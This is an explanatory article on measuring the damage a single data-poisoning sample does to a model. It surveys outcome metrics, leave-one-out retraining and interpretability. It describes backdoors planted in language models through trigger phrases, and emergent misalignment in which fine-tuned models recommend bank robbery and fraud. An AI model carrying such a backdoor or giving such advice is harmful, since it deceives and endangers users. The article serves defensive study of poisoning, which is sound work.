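# Measuring the damage a single poisoning sample does to a model, and what interpretability can contribute

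## Data poisoning and the question of one sample's damage

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data. An attacker adds or alters examples so that the trained model behaves worse. Each of these examples is a poisoning sample, and all the poisoning samples in one training set make up the poison set. Developers are exposed because they gather data from sources they do not control, such as web pages, user submissions and outside contractors. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that people who build datasets often invite contributions from outsiders, whom ordinary computer security tries to keep out. Most research on poisoning examines whether an attack works or how to stop it, rather than the narrower question of how much of the harm comes from one particular sample.

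### How training turns samples into a model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. A simple spam filter might have one parameter per word; a large language model has billions. Training relies on a loss function $\ell(z,\theta)$, which expresses as a single number how badly the model does on a sample $z$. For a spam filter the loss is high when the filter gives the correct label a low probability. For a language model it is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. The training procedure looks for parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ samples small:

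$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta)$$

It finds them with the gradient, $\nabla_\theta \ell$, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly, so a small step against the slopes lowers the loss. The procedure takes many such steps, usually computing each from a small batch $B$ of samples:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{z\in B}\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta_t)$$

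The step size $\eta$ is called the learning rate. A poisoning sample enters this sum as any other sample does, and shifts the parameters towards values that would lower its own loss. The size of this shift does not by itself measure the damage, because later batches can undo or reinforce it, and a change in the parameters need not change any behaviour that anyone cares about.

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set, often a few thousand questions with the desired answers. Poisoning samples can enter at either stage, though one sample among 6,000 is a far larger share of the data than one web page among billions.

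### Three aims, and a case that needs no trigger

Surveys usually classify poisoning by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes a 2008 example in which training messages labelled as spam contained long runs of words from legitimate email, and the filter then blocked legitimate email. Targeted poisoning aims to cause an error on one chosen input. Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system classifies one particular person saying one particular digit. The third kind installs a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For instance, an image classifier from 2017 assigned any picture with a small added patch to a class the attacker chose. A backdoor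 is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted.

Vassilev and colleagues note that availability poisoning normally shows up in standard performance figures. But a standard evaluation can miss a backdoor entirely, because the test inputs do not contain the trigger.

Emergent misalignment does not fit this scheme well. The term means broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code and the model began giving malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from synthetic bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples per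 field. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The question contained no trigger. Correct advice in the same fields produced no such behaviour.

The effect also occurs in models other than GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of their answers to open-ended questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on harmless advice from the same fields.

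The measurement is the same whether someone planted the bad advice or it slipped in through carelessness. This case is awkward because the resulting behaviour is far removed from the sample's content. A mechanic can see that a piece of car advice is wrong, but not how much it adds to a tendency to recommend bank robbery. Dark content is not enough to cause such behaviour either. Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human-written web documents about villains and domination, and this did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while machine-written question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents did. Even among samples of plainly bad advice, some matter more than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that removing a random fifth of a set of bad career advice left the misalignment rate near 45%, whereas removing a fifth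 chosen by estimated influence could lower it to about 40% or raise it to almost 55%.

### Qiu's question

Wenjun Qiu includes the measurement problem in a list of open questions in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022). In the second item, Qiu asks how to measure the quality of an attacker's samples, whether this is "related to machine learning interpretability", and which metric is most appropriate for "the negative impact of an individual poisoning sample". Strictly, the interpretability question is about the quality of the samples. But Qiu lists the ability to evade detection as a separate item, so a "good" sample here is more or less a damaging one, and the question also applies to measuring damage. The survey doesn't answer the question about the metric or the one about interpretability.

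Candidate measures already existed when Qiu was writing. Qiu observes that researchers commonly judge an attack by the model's loss, and mentions a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which tests how training samples affect the model and discards those that significantly lower its accuracy. This test already measures one sample's damage, but it is a poor measure for targeted attacks, as Qiu remarks, because a sample aimed at a single input need not lower overall accuracy. The hard part is deciding which measure is "most appropriate". Three years later, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, still judged the existing metrics often insufficient for the subtler effects of poisoning on deep networks.

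In simple models, a single poisoning sample can do enough damage to be worth measuring. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one sample can be enough to install a backdoor in a linear model or a ReLU network, a common type of neural network. For large language models, the evidence mostly concerns groups of samples, so it is harder to determine how much any one sample contributes.

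### Who needs an answer

A defender who screens training data has thousands or millions of samples and time to inspect only a few. A ranking by damage is enough if it takes little compute and puts the worst samples near the top. Reading the samples one by one cannot replace this ranking. In the experiments of *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every fine-tuning sample was appropriate in its own context, so a screener looking for bad samples would have found none to remove. Yet the share of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29–51%.

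An investigator starts with a model that has already done something wrong and looks for the samples responsible for that particular behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give this as the main reason for tracing behaviour back to data, especially unintended behaviour. Knowing that a sample is generally harmful is of little use to the investigator, who may be about to blame a data supplier and needs to know that the fault would have been smaller without the samples in question.

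To estimate risk, an evaluator needs to know how much harm a sample does, and a ranking can't show this because even a harmless dataset has a top-ranked sample. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) illustrates the need for such an estimate at the level of a whole dataset. The forecaster receives 1,000 training examples, the fine-tuning settings and the rate at which the model already picks misaligned answers, then estimates the probability that fine-tuning will raise that rate.

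### Two meanings of interpretability

Interpretability is the study of why a model behaves as it does. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish three kinds of explanation, which attribute behavior to features of the input, to training data or to components inside the model. The last two are relevant to Qiu's question, but input features, such as the words of a prompt, help little in identifying which training sample did harm.

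Training data attribution explains a model's behaviour by the samples it was trained on. If a model recommends fraud, for example, the explanation is a list of training examples, each scored for its effect on that recommendation. Zhang and colleagues trace the approach to the old statistical idea of removing a data point, refitting the model and seeing what changes. Many later methods try to approximate the result without refitting.

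Explanations by internals use activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though behavioural tests still showed no misalignment at that level.

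Other experiments intervene during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing such a persona direction throughout one kind of lightweight fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, whereas removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. It also reports that, in one case, steering a model away from the persona during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. That result comes from a single run per condition, but it is a reason not to assume that suppressing the persona direction reliably reduces harm.

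Training data attribution at least has the right form for Qiu's purpose, since it assigns a number to each sample. An explanation based on internals describes the finished model, to which every sample contributed, so a further step is needed to connect the model's state to one sample. Kowal and colleagues propose a way to make that connection.

### What any measure has to fix

Suppose someone reports that a sample did two points of damage. Written out, the claim looks something like this:

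$$D(z)=\phi\big(A(S\cup\{z\})\big)-\phi\big(A(S)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the sample, $S$ is the other training data, and $A$ is the training procedure, which turns a dataset into a model. The outcome function $\phi$ is the quantity we compute from the trained model to measure damage, with higher values meaning worse behaviour. The number two means little unless we know all four.

The comparison model, $A(S)$, is normally retrained without the sample, but other choices are reasonable. *Alignment Forecasting* uses the model as it was before fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues use a model fine-tuned on harmless advice from the same field, so that changes due merely to the subject matter cancel out. If the sample is an altered version of an original, leaving it out and restoring the original give two different baselines. The measured damage also depends on the training settings. According to *Overtrained,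 Not Misaligned* (2026), lowering GPT-4o's learning rate to 0.03 times its previous value, with the same samples, eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment while preserving 97.7% of performance on the training task. Even with fixed settings, training involves chance, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list sensitivity to that chance among the objections to measuring a sample's effect by leaving it out.

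The damage a sample does also depends on the other training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They saw no successful backdoor with 100 such documents, but with 250 they saw one at every model size. A document that had no visible effect in the smaller poison set was therefore part of a working backdoor in the larger one, so it would be odd to call its damage a fixed property of the document.

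The amount of clean data seems to matter less in that experiment than one might expect, since the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much of it as the smallest and were just as vulnerable. Clean data may matter more for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues had to make 25% of the data bad before misalignment appeared with health advice, and 75% with code. But they held the total at 6,000 samples, so the number of bad samples rose with their share, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. *Activation Oracles* (2025) offers some evidence that the share matters. After fine-tuning on half harmful advice and half ordinary chat, five of six models showed negligible emergent misalignment, and the sixth showed 18%.

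The measured damage can depend heavily on the choice of outcome. Souly and colleagues measured their backdoor by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200. The same models wrote coherent text on prompts without the trigger, so an outcome function that averages over ordinary prompts would put the total damage from all 250 documents close to zero.

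## What counts as damage

The gibberish backdoor was severe or negligible depending on the outcome function $\phi$. The literature on poisoning offers at least six candidates for $\phi$.

### Six outcome functions

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the answer a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to an input $x$, and let $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)$ be clean, held-out test samples. Write $x_j^*$ for the input $x_j$ with the trigger added, $x_t$ for the single input the poisoner targets, and $y_p$ for the answer the poisoner wants. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In every row of the table, a higher value is worse.

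| Outcome | $\phi(\theta)$ |
|---|---|
| Clean test loss | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \ell\big((x_j,y_j),\theta\big)$ |
| Clean error rate (100% minus accuracy) | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x_j)\neq y_j]$ |
| Target loss | $-\ell\big((x_t,y_p),\theta\big)$ |
| Attack success rate | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x_j^*)=y_p]$ |
| Judged trait score | average of $J\big(q,f_\theta(q)\big)$ over a set of questions $q$ |
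| Distance moved by the parameters | $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2$ |

Target loss has a minus sign because a successful attack lowers the loss on the answer the poisoner wants. The loss on the correct answer is an alternative, but it also rises when the model makes some other mistake. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model gives exactly the poisoner's answer.

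An attack success rate means little on its own, because a model that always answers $y_p$ scores 100% without having a backdoor. In an experiment where the trigger should make a model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues therefore also report clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model does not switch, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts containing a phrase similar to the trigger.

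A trait such as misalignment has no correct label, so a grader $J$, usually another language model, scores the answers. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort replies to harmful requests into compliance and refusal. They preferred the language switch for some of their pretraining experiments, partly because a model's general ability can bias a harmfulness score. Other researchers replace the grader with a measurement of the model's own activations along a direction that corresponds to the trait.

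In the last row, $\theta_0$ is the parameters of the comparison model. Distance is a poor measure of harm because helpful samples move the parameters too. It can also be large when nothing has changed for ordinary users. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* proves this for linear models whose clean data leave some direction of the input space unused, as happens when some image pixels never vary. A poisoning sample in that direction changes the model only along that direction, so the poisoned and clean models make identical predictions on all clean data.

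### A backdoor that barely changes clean loss

A hypothetical filter labels online comments as abusive or harmless. Its developer trains it twice, once without a poisoning sample and once with it, and tests both versions on 10,000 clean comments. The poisoner wants the filter to label abusive comments "harmless" when they contain a trigger phrase, so the developer also tests both versions on 1,000 abusive comments with that phrase added.

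| | Without the sample | With the sample | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test loss | 0.1800 | 0.1803 | 0.0003 |
| Clean error rate | 5.00% | 5.02% | 0.02 points |
| Attack success rate | 3% | 91% | 88 points |

Two extra mistakes in 10,000 comments could easily be chance, and would not make anyone suspect the sample. Yet the same sample causes the model to let through 880 more of the 1,000 abusive comments that contain the trigger.

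Clean error and attack success differ here mainly in the inputs they average over. The poisoner decides when to use the trigger, so weighting inputs by their frequency in past traffic doesn't show how much harm the backdoor will do. Suppose that one real comment in 100,000 is abusive and contains the trigger. With that weighting, the backdoor adds only $0.88\times 0.00001$ to the overall error rate, or about 0.0009 percentage points, which is less than a twentieth of the 0.02 points that might be noise.

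Poisoning can even appear to improve a model if damage is measured by ordinary accuracy. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It scored 75% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 95% for the original model and 50% for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 samples without any poisoning. Its accuracy was therefore 25 points higher than that of the model fine-tuned without poison. The researchers suggest that the poisoned training set was more varied. Each score rests on only 100 questions, but the three models rank in the same order on two other benchmarks.

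### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, introduced this defence along with the 2008 attack on spam filters. For each candidate message $Q$, the defender draws a small training set $T_k$ of 20 messages and a validation set $V_k$ of 50, and repeats this five times. The filter trains on $T_k$ alone and on $T_k$ plus $Q$, and the message's score is the average increase in errors:

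$$D(Q)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\Big[\text{errors on }V_k\text{ after }T_k\cup\{Q\}\;-\;\text{errors on }V_k\text{ after }T_k\Big]$$

This is the general definition of damage, with the number of errors as the outcome function, averaged over five small sets of the other training data.

Each attack message padded with ordinary words reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, whereas ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every one of these attack messages and no others. Nelson and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary, and it tested only 120 ordinary spam messages.

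The figure of 4.4 means that some ordinary spam, though not poisoned, does considerable damage by this measure, because a single message has a large influence in a training set of 20. Small training sets reveal an effect that might be too small to detect among 10,000 messages, but the score then describes a filter trained on far too little data for real use. The score is useful for ranking messages against each other but would be misleading as an estimate of harm to the real filter.

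The test is weak against targeted poisoning, as Qiu noted. In what Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack, the poisoner wants the filter to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The filter may block that email and still classify all 50 validation messages as before. The test also misses backdoors, as does any evaluation that doesn't include the trigger. The retraining is sound in both cases, and a defender who knew the target could measure the loss on it and might see the damage immediately, but defenders rarely know the target. The test also adds samples one at a time, so it misses those that do harm only in combination with others, and a better outcome function would not fix this.

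### Losses and success rates

Loss varies continuously, while accuracy and attack success change only when an answer flips. This makes a large difference when measuring the damage from a single sample. Suppose the comment filter gives the correct label "abusive" a probability of 0.97 for some comment. One poisoning sample lowers this to 0.60, and a second lowers it to 0.45, at which point the filter's answer flips to "harmless". The loss, taken as the negative logarithm of the probability, rises from 0.03 to 0.51 and then to 0.80. The first sample therefore adds 0.48 to the loss and the second adds 0.29, but measured by attack success, all the damage comes from the second.

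Success rates also have limited resolution. Xu and colleagues run each attack eight times, so their success rate for one target can only be a multiple of one eighth, and a smaller effect may not show.

A change in a continuous outcome may not matter to anyone. Souly and colleagues chose their perplexity threshold because text beyond it was noticeably degraded. Perplexity is also an awkward scale for adding up contributions, because two samples that each raise it by 50 may have affected the model differently. It is the exponential of the average loss per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), so a rise from 10 to 60 corresponds to 1.8 units of loss, while a rise from 100 to 150 corresponds to only 0.4.

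For measuring one sample, a continuous outcome on the right inputs seems the better choice, with a success rate reported alongside it to show whether the change matters in practice. The definition of damage should also specify when to measure it, because backdoors that are equally effective at first can differ later. Souly and colleagues installed the language-switching backdoor in three ways, each of which reached a success rate near 100%, and then continued training on clean data. The success rates fell at different speeds, and in a comparison of two of the backdoors, the one that faded faster at first was stronger by the end.

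### Damage done and damage possible

All of this concerns what a given sample did in a given training run. Theoretical work usually asks about the worst sample that anyone could have added:

$$D_{\max}(S)=\max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}\;\Big[\phi\big(A(S\cup\{z\})\big)-\phi\big(A(S)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of samples open to the poisoner. This maximum depends on the training data, the training procedure and the limits on the poisoner, but not on whether anyone has actually poisoned the model. An evaluator estimating risk may want it, but it doesn't help an investigator who has found a suspicious sample, because most samples do far less damage than the maximum.

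In rare cases $D_{\max}$ is known exactly. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, study databases that use a fitted straight line to predict where an entry sits in a sorted list. They prove that an existing search method finds the single added entry that raises the squared error most. Repeating the search to add several entries one at a time does not always find the worst set, and in one example the most damaging single entry is not in the most damaging pair. Over 3,000 test cases small enough to solve exactly, the one-at-a-time search reached at least 93% of the largest possible error.

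The one-poison theorems cover more interesting models but hold only under many conditions. The poisoner must know the size of the training set, the learning algorithm and its settings, and bounds on the size of inputs and outputs, but doesn't need to know any individual training sample. For linear regression, the poisoner must also be able to query the trained model. The theorem for ReLU networks requires very wide layers without bias terms (the constants that most networks add at each layer), weights that stay close to their random starting values, and a known limit on how fast the output changes near the poisoning sample.

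Given all this, one sample installs, with high probability, a backdoor that works on every clean input once the trigger is added. The same paper also bounds the harm to ordinary performance. Let $r$ be the expected gap between the trained model and the best possible predictor. With $n$ training samples,

$$r_{\text{clean}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-1/n}\;r_{\text{poisoned}}$$

where the right-hand side measures the gap on a mixture of clean data and a $1/n$ share of the poisoning sample. For 1,000 samples the factor is about 1.001, so a model that has learned the mixture well must also do well on clean data. In tests on five classification datasets the backdoor worked on every triggered test input, with at most a modest drop in clean accuracy.

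Removing that one sample returns the attack success rate to its level before the sample was added and hardly changes clean accuracy. But the theorems establish only that such a sample exists under their conditions. They give no reason to expect a typical poisoning sample to have this effect, and the sample they guarantee may lie far outside the range of ordinary data, where a filter might catch it.

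### Doses

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) concerns how many poisoning samples a defence can tolerate for a single test input. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean samples from which any reasonable learning method can get this input right with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that with a training set of $N$ samples, no defence can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoning samples, up to a constant factor. Beyond that number, a poisoner can reduce the chance of a correct answer to the level of guessing. The conjecture assumes a strong poisoner, who knows the true distribution of the data and can remove samples as well as insert them.

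Intuitively, if a learner needs $n$ samples to learn the task, and one sample in every $n$ is poisoned, then any batch large enough to learn from will contain at least one poisoned sample on average. The three researchers prove the rule in several idealised settings. In one, every input has an unrelated label, so the learner can only memorise. In another, each class is a round cloud of normally distributed points.

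If $N$ is 50,000 and we ignore the constant factor, an easy image that takes 500 samples to learn would withstand about 100 poisoning samples, and a hard one that takes 5,000 would withstand about 10. If that many poisoning samples take the model from nearly certain to nearly guessing, the average damage per sample is roughly $n/N$, or about one percentage point for the easy image and ten for the hard one. This is an average over a well-chosen poison set and doesn't show how much damage each sample in the set does.

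On this account, more clean data should dilute the poison, which seems to conflict with the near-constant counts in language models. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the success of a given number of poisoning samples. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, likewise found that success levelled off beyond about 50 poisoning samples, largely regardless of model or dataset size.

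The conflict is probably only apparent. The conjecture limits what the *best* defence could achieve, whereas these models had no special defence. The conjecture is also easiest to apply to ordinary inputs, where clean samples teach the right answer and so compete with the poison. A rare trigger phrase does not occur in the clean data, so more clean data does little to contradict the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to their Llama results that allows a rough estimate for individual samples. With $\beta$ poisoning samples in a fine-tuning set of size $n$,

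$$\text{attack success rate}\approx 0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

For $n=10{,}000$, the formula implies that the first poisoning sample raises the success rate by about 0.02 percentage points, the eleventh by 3.7 and the fiftieth by 0.07. The samples are of the same kind, and their effects differ only because of how many are already present. The amount of clean data matters very little, since three or four more poisoning samples are enough to offset a hundredfold increase in the fine-tuning set, from 1,000 to 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact figures are unreliable, but with any curve that starts flat, climbs steeply and levels off, a sample's effect depends on how many are already present.

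A near-constant count therefore doesn't mean that each sample does the same damage. The count also depends on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the number of samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth.

### Strong samples and susceptible targets

An attack can succeed because the poisoning samples are strong or because the target is weak. Xu and colleagues separate the two by keeping the attack method fixed and varying the target. They altered 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and tried to make the model misclassify 100 test photographs of planes as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

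They propose four measures of susceptibility, none of which requires an attack. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of correct answers that a model gives to the target over the whole course of clean training. With $M$ training runs of $N$ passes through the data each,

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\big]$$

where $y_t$ is the correct label and $f_{m,n}$ is the model in run $m$ after pass $n$. A photograph that the model gets right early and always has an EPA near 1 and should be hard to poison. Of three photographs of cars, one with an EPA of 0.9988 gave way in 22% of attacks, one at 0.6775 in 90%, and one at 0.0275 in 99%. Among planes, the 50 targets with the highest EPA had an average attack success rate of 47.28%, and the 50 with the lowest had 93.83%.

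The finished model's confidence is no substitute for EPA, because it misses information from the training history. In a comparison of planes that the model classified with over 98% confidence on average, the success rate was 47% for the group with higher EPA and 91% for the group with lower EPA, although the lower-EPA group had slightly higher final confidence.

When the correct label is unknown, the dominant prediction score replaces it in the formula with the label the model gave most often. This score tracks EPA closely among easy images, but both measures are much better at separating extreme targets than at ranking ordinary ones. Over 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was only −0.144 for the main attack method, so EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation. For another method, the correlation was −0.511.

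Neither score takes account of which wrong answer the poisoner wants. Poisoning distance does:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\;f(x_t;\,\theta_c-\eta\,g)=y_p\}$$

The quantity $\delta$ is the smallest step size at which a single step from the clean parameters $\theta_c$ changes the answer to $y_p$. The step goes against $g$, the gradient of the loss on the target with the poisoner's label. Despite its name, $\delta$ is only the step size; the distance travelled is $\delta$ times the length of $g$. The fourth measure, the budget lower bound, estimates the smallest share of poisoned data that could keep a model at the parameters this step reaches, against the pull of the clean data.

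To check these two measures, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong answer that was easiest to induce with the hardest for each class of target. They first removed the 1,135 of 9,000 cases in which the clean model already gave the poisoner's answer, since a success there involves no damage. Each measure ordered the two answers correctly for eight of the ten classes. Both were wrong for horses, and the spread within each class was usually larger than the difference between the averages.

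Targets differ most in susceptibility when the poison set is small. For photographs of dogs, altering 1% of the training data gave success rates of 96% for high-EPA targets and 99% for low-EPA ones, while altering 0.1% gave 26% and 66%. One sample among 50,000 is 0.002%, so the choice of target may matter even more for a single sample, though that is an extrapolation. The measures can also fail. On a harder collection with 200 classes, one attack succeeded against 66% of the high-EPA targets and 25% of the low-EPA ones, the reverse of the expected order. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned its task well enough for its training history to be informative.

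A comparison of two poisoning samples has to use the same target or average over the same set of targets. Otherwise, one sample may rank as more damaging only because it targeted a photograph the model was already unsure of.

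## Retraining with and without the sample

Once a developer has settled on an outcome function and a set of test inputs, the most direct way to measure a sample's damage is to train the model again without it. Let $T$ be the full training set, including the sample $z$. The leave-one-out effect is

$$D_{\text{LOO}}(z)=\phi\big(A(T)\big)-\phi\big(A(T\setminus\{z\})\big)$$

This is the general definition of damage, with the rest of the real training set as the other data, so a positive value again means the sample made the model worse. Much of the literature subtracts in the opposite order, so harmful samples get negative scores.

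Checking one suspicious sample takes one extra training run, since the developer already has the model trained on the full dataset. Scoring all $n$ samples takes $n$ extra runs, or 6,000 for a fine-tuning set of 6,000 samples. Few organisations could afford to repeat a large language model's pretraining even once for this purpose, which is why influence functions and other methods are meant to estimate the effect without retraining.

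### An exact answer in linear regression

The idea of measuring a sample's effect by leaving it out comes from regression diagnostics, which statisticians developed largely in the 1970s to find data points with an undue effect on a fitted line. In ordinary linear regression, an exact formula gives the effect of removing any one point without refitting the model.

Let $x_i$ be the inputs of sample $i$, $y_i$ its label, $X$ the matrix with one row of inputs per sample, and $\hat\beta$ the fitted coefficients. The residual $e_i=y_i-x_i^\top\hat\beta$ is the gap between the label and the prediction. The leverage is

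$$h_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$$

Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and is the rate at which the prediction for sample $i$ follows the sample's own label. With a leverage of 0.9, raising the label by 1 raises the prediction there by 0.9. Only the inputs affect it, so a wrong label does not change a sample's leverage. Removing sample $i$ changes the coefficients as follows, where $\hat\beta_{(-i)}$ is the fit without it:

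$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(-i)}=\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}$$

The numerator is the usual first-order estimate. It is too small because it uses the residual from a line that the sample has already pulled towards itself. Dividing by $1-h_i$ gives the residual from the line fitted without the sample.

Take the model $y=bx$, with clean points $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$ and one poisoning sample, $(4,-4)$. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$:

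$$b_{\text{clean}}=\frac{1+4+9}{1+4+9}=1,\qquad b_{\text{poisoned}}=\frac{14-16}{14+16}=-\frac{2}{30}\approx-0.067$$

Adding the sample changes the prediction at $x=2$ from 2 to −0.133. If the outcome function is the squared error on a clean test point $(2,2)$, the error rises from 0 to 4.55, so the sample's damage is 4.55.

The formula gives the same change in slope without a second fit. The poisoning sample has leverage $16/30\approx0.533$ and residual $-4+0.267=-3.733$. The first-order estimate is $4\times(-3.733)/30\approx-0.498$, less than half the true change. Dividing by $1-0.533$ gives −1.067, the exact change from 1 to −0.067. In a regression with thousands of samples and a few coefficients, most leverages are tiny and the correction makes little difference, but a single sample far from the rest can still have a leverage near 1.

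Cook's distance, which the statistician R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, adds up the squared changes in all the predictions when one sample goes. With $p$ coefficients and a mean squared error of $s^2$,

$$C_i=\frac{\sum_j\big(\hat y_j-\hat y_{j(-i)}\big)^2}{p\,s^2}=\frac{e_i^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}$$

In the example, it is 3.43 for the poisoning sample, 0.63 for $(3,3)$ and less than 0.1 for the other two points. A common rule of thumb is to inspect anything above 1. The residuals alone are much less helpful because they are similar for two of the points. The poisoned line misses $(3,3)$ by 3.2 and the poisoning sample by 3.7.

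Cook's distance has no sign, however, so it measures influence rather than damage. Removing $(3,3)$ while the poison remains would raise the squared error at $x=2$ from 4.55 to 9.29. This clean point therefore has a leave-one-out effect of −4.74, reducing the error slightly more than the poisoning sample increases it. In the clean data, removing it would change nothing, since the other two points already give a slope of 1.

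DFFITS, from 1980, is the change in the prediction for the removed sample itself, divided by an estimate of that prediction's standard error:

$$\text{DFFITS}_i=\frac{\hat y_i-\hat y_{i(-i)}}{s_{(-i)}\sqrt{h_i}}$$

Here $s_{(-i)}$ is the typical error of the fit without sample $i$. At $x=4$ the prediction drops from 4 to −0.27. The clean points lie exactly on a line, so $s_{(-i)}$ is zero and DFFITS has no finite value. Real data always scatter a little, so DFFITS would be large but finite.

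### The same seed does not isolate one sample

Training a neural network twice on the same data can produce two different models, whereas linear regression gives one answer for each dataset. Besides the data, the trained network depends on its random starting parameters, the order of the training data and sometimes the hardware's rounding behaviour. We write the model trained on $T$ as $A(T,\xi)$, where $\xi$ stands for all this randomness.

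Using the same random seed with and without the sample may not isolate the sample's effect, because training can amplify tiny differences. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice, changing only one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, the two models' accuracies differed by 10.42 percentage points. By the end of training the gap had shrunk to about 0.12 points, but the models still differed. When they repeated this many times with different weights, accuracy varied nearly as much as when they changed every source of randomness at once. Changing every source gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.26 points over 100 runs, and two models gave different answers to about 10.7% of the test images.

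Leaving out a sample changes the parameters by far more than one rounding step. Two runs with the same seed, one with the sample and one without, therefore differ partly because of what the model learned from the sample and partly because almost any other change would also have made them diverge.

Fine-tuning may be less affected. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also made identical training runs diverge by changing a single weight, but only early in training, and they found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than networks starting from random weights. However, stability varied widely between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made a language model less stable. Summers and Dinneen found that sensitivity declined more slowly. In their experiments, accuracy varied nearly as much when the randomness began after 50 of 500 passes as when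 it began at the start. The two results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue once it began, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change.

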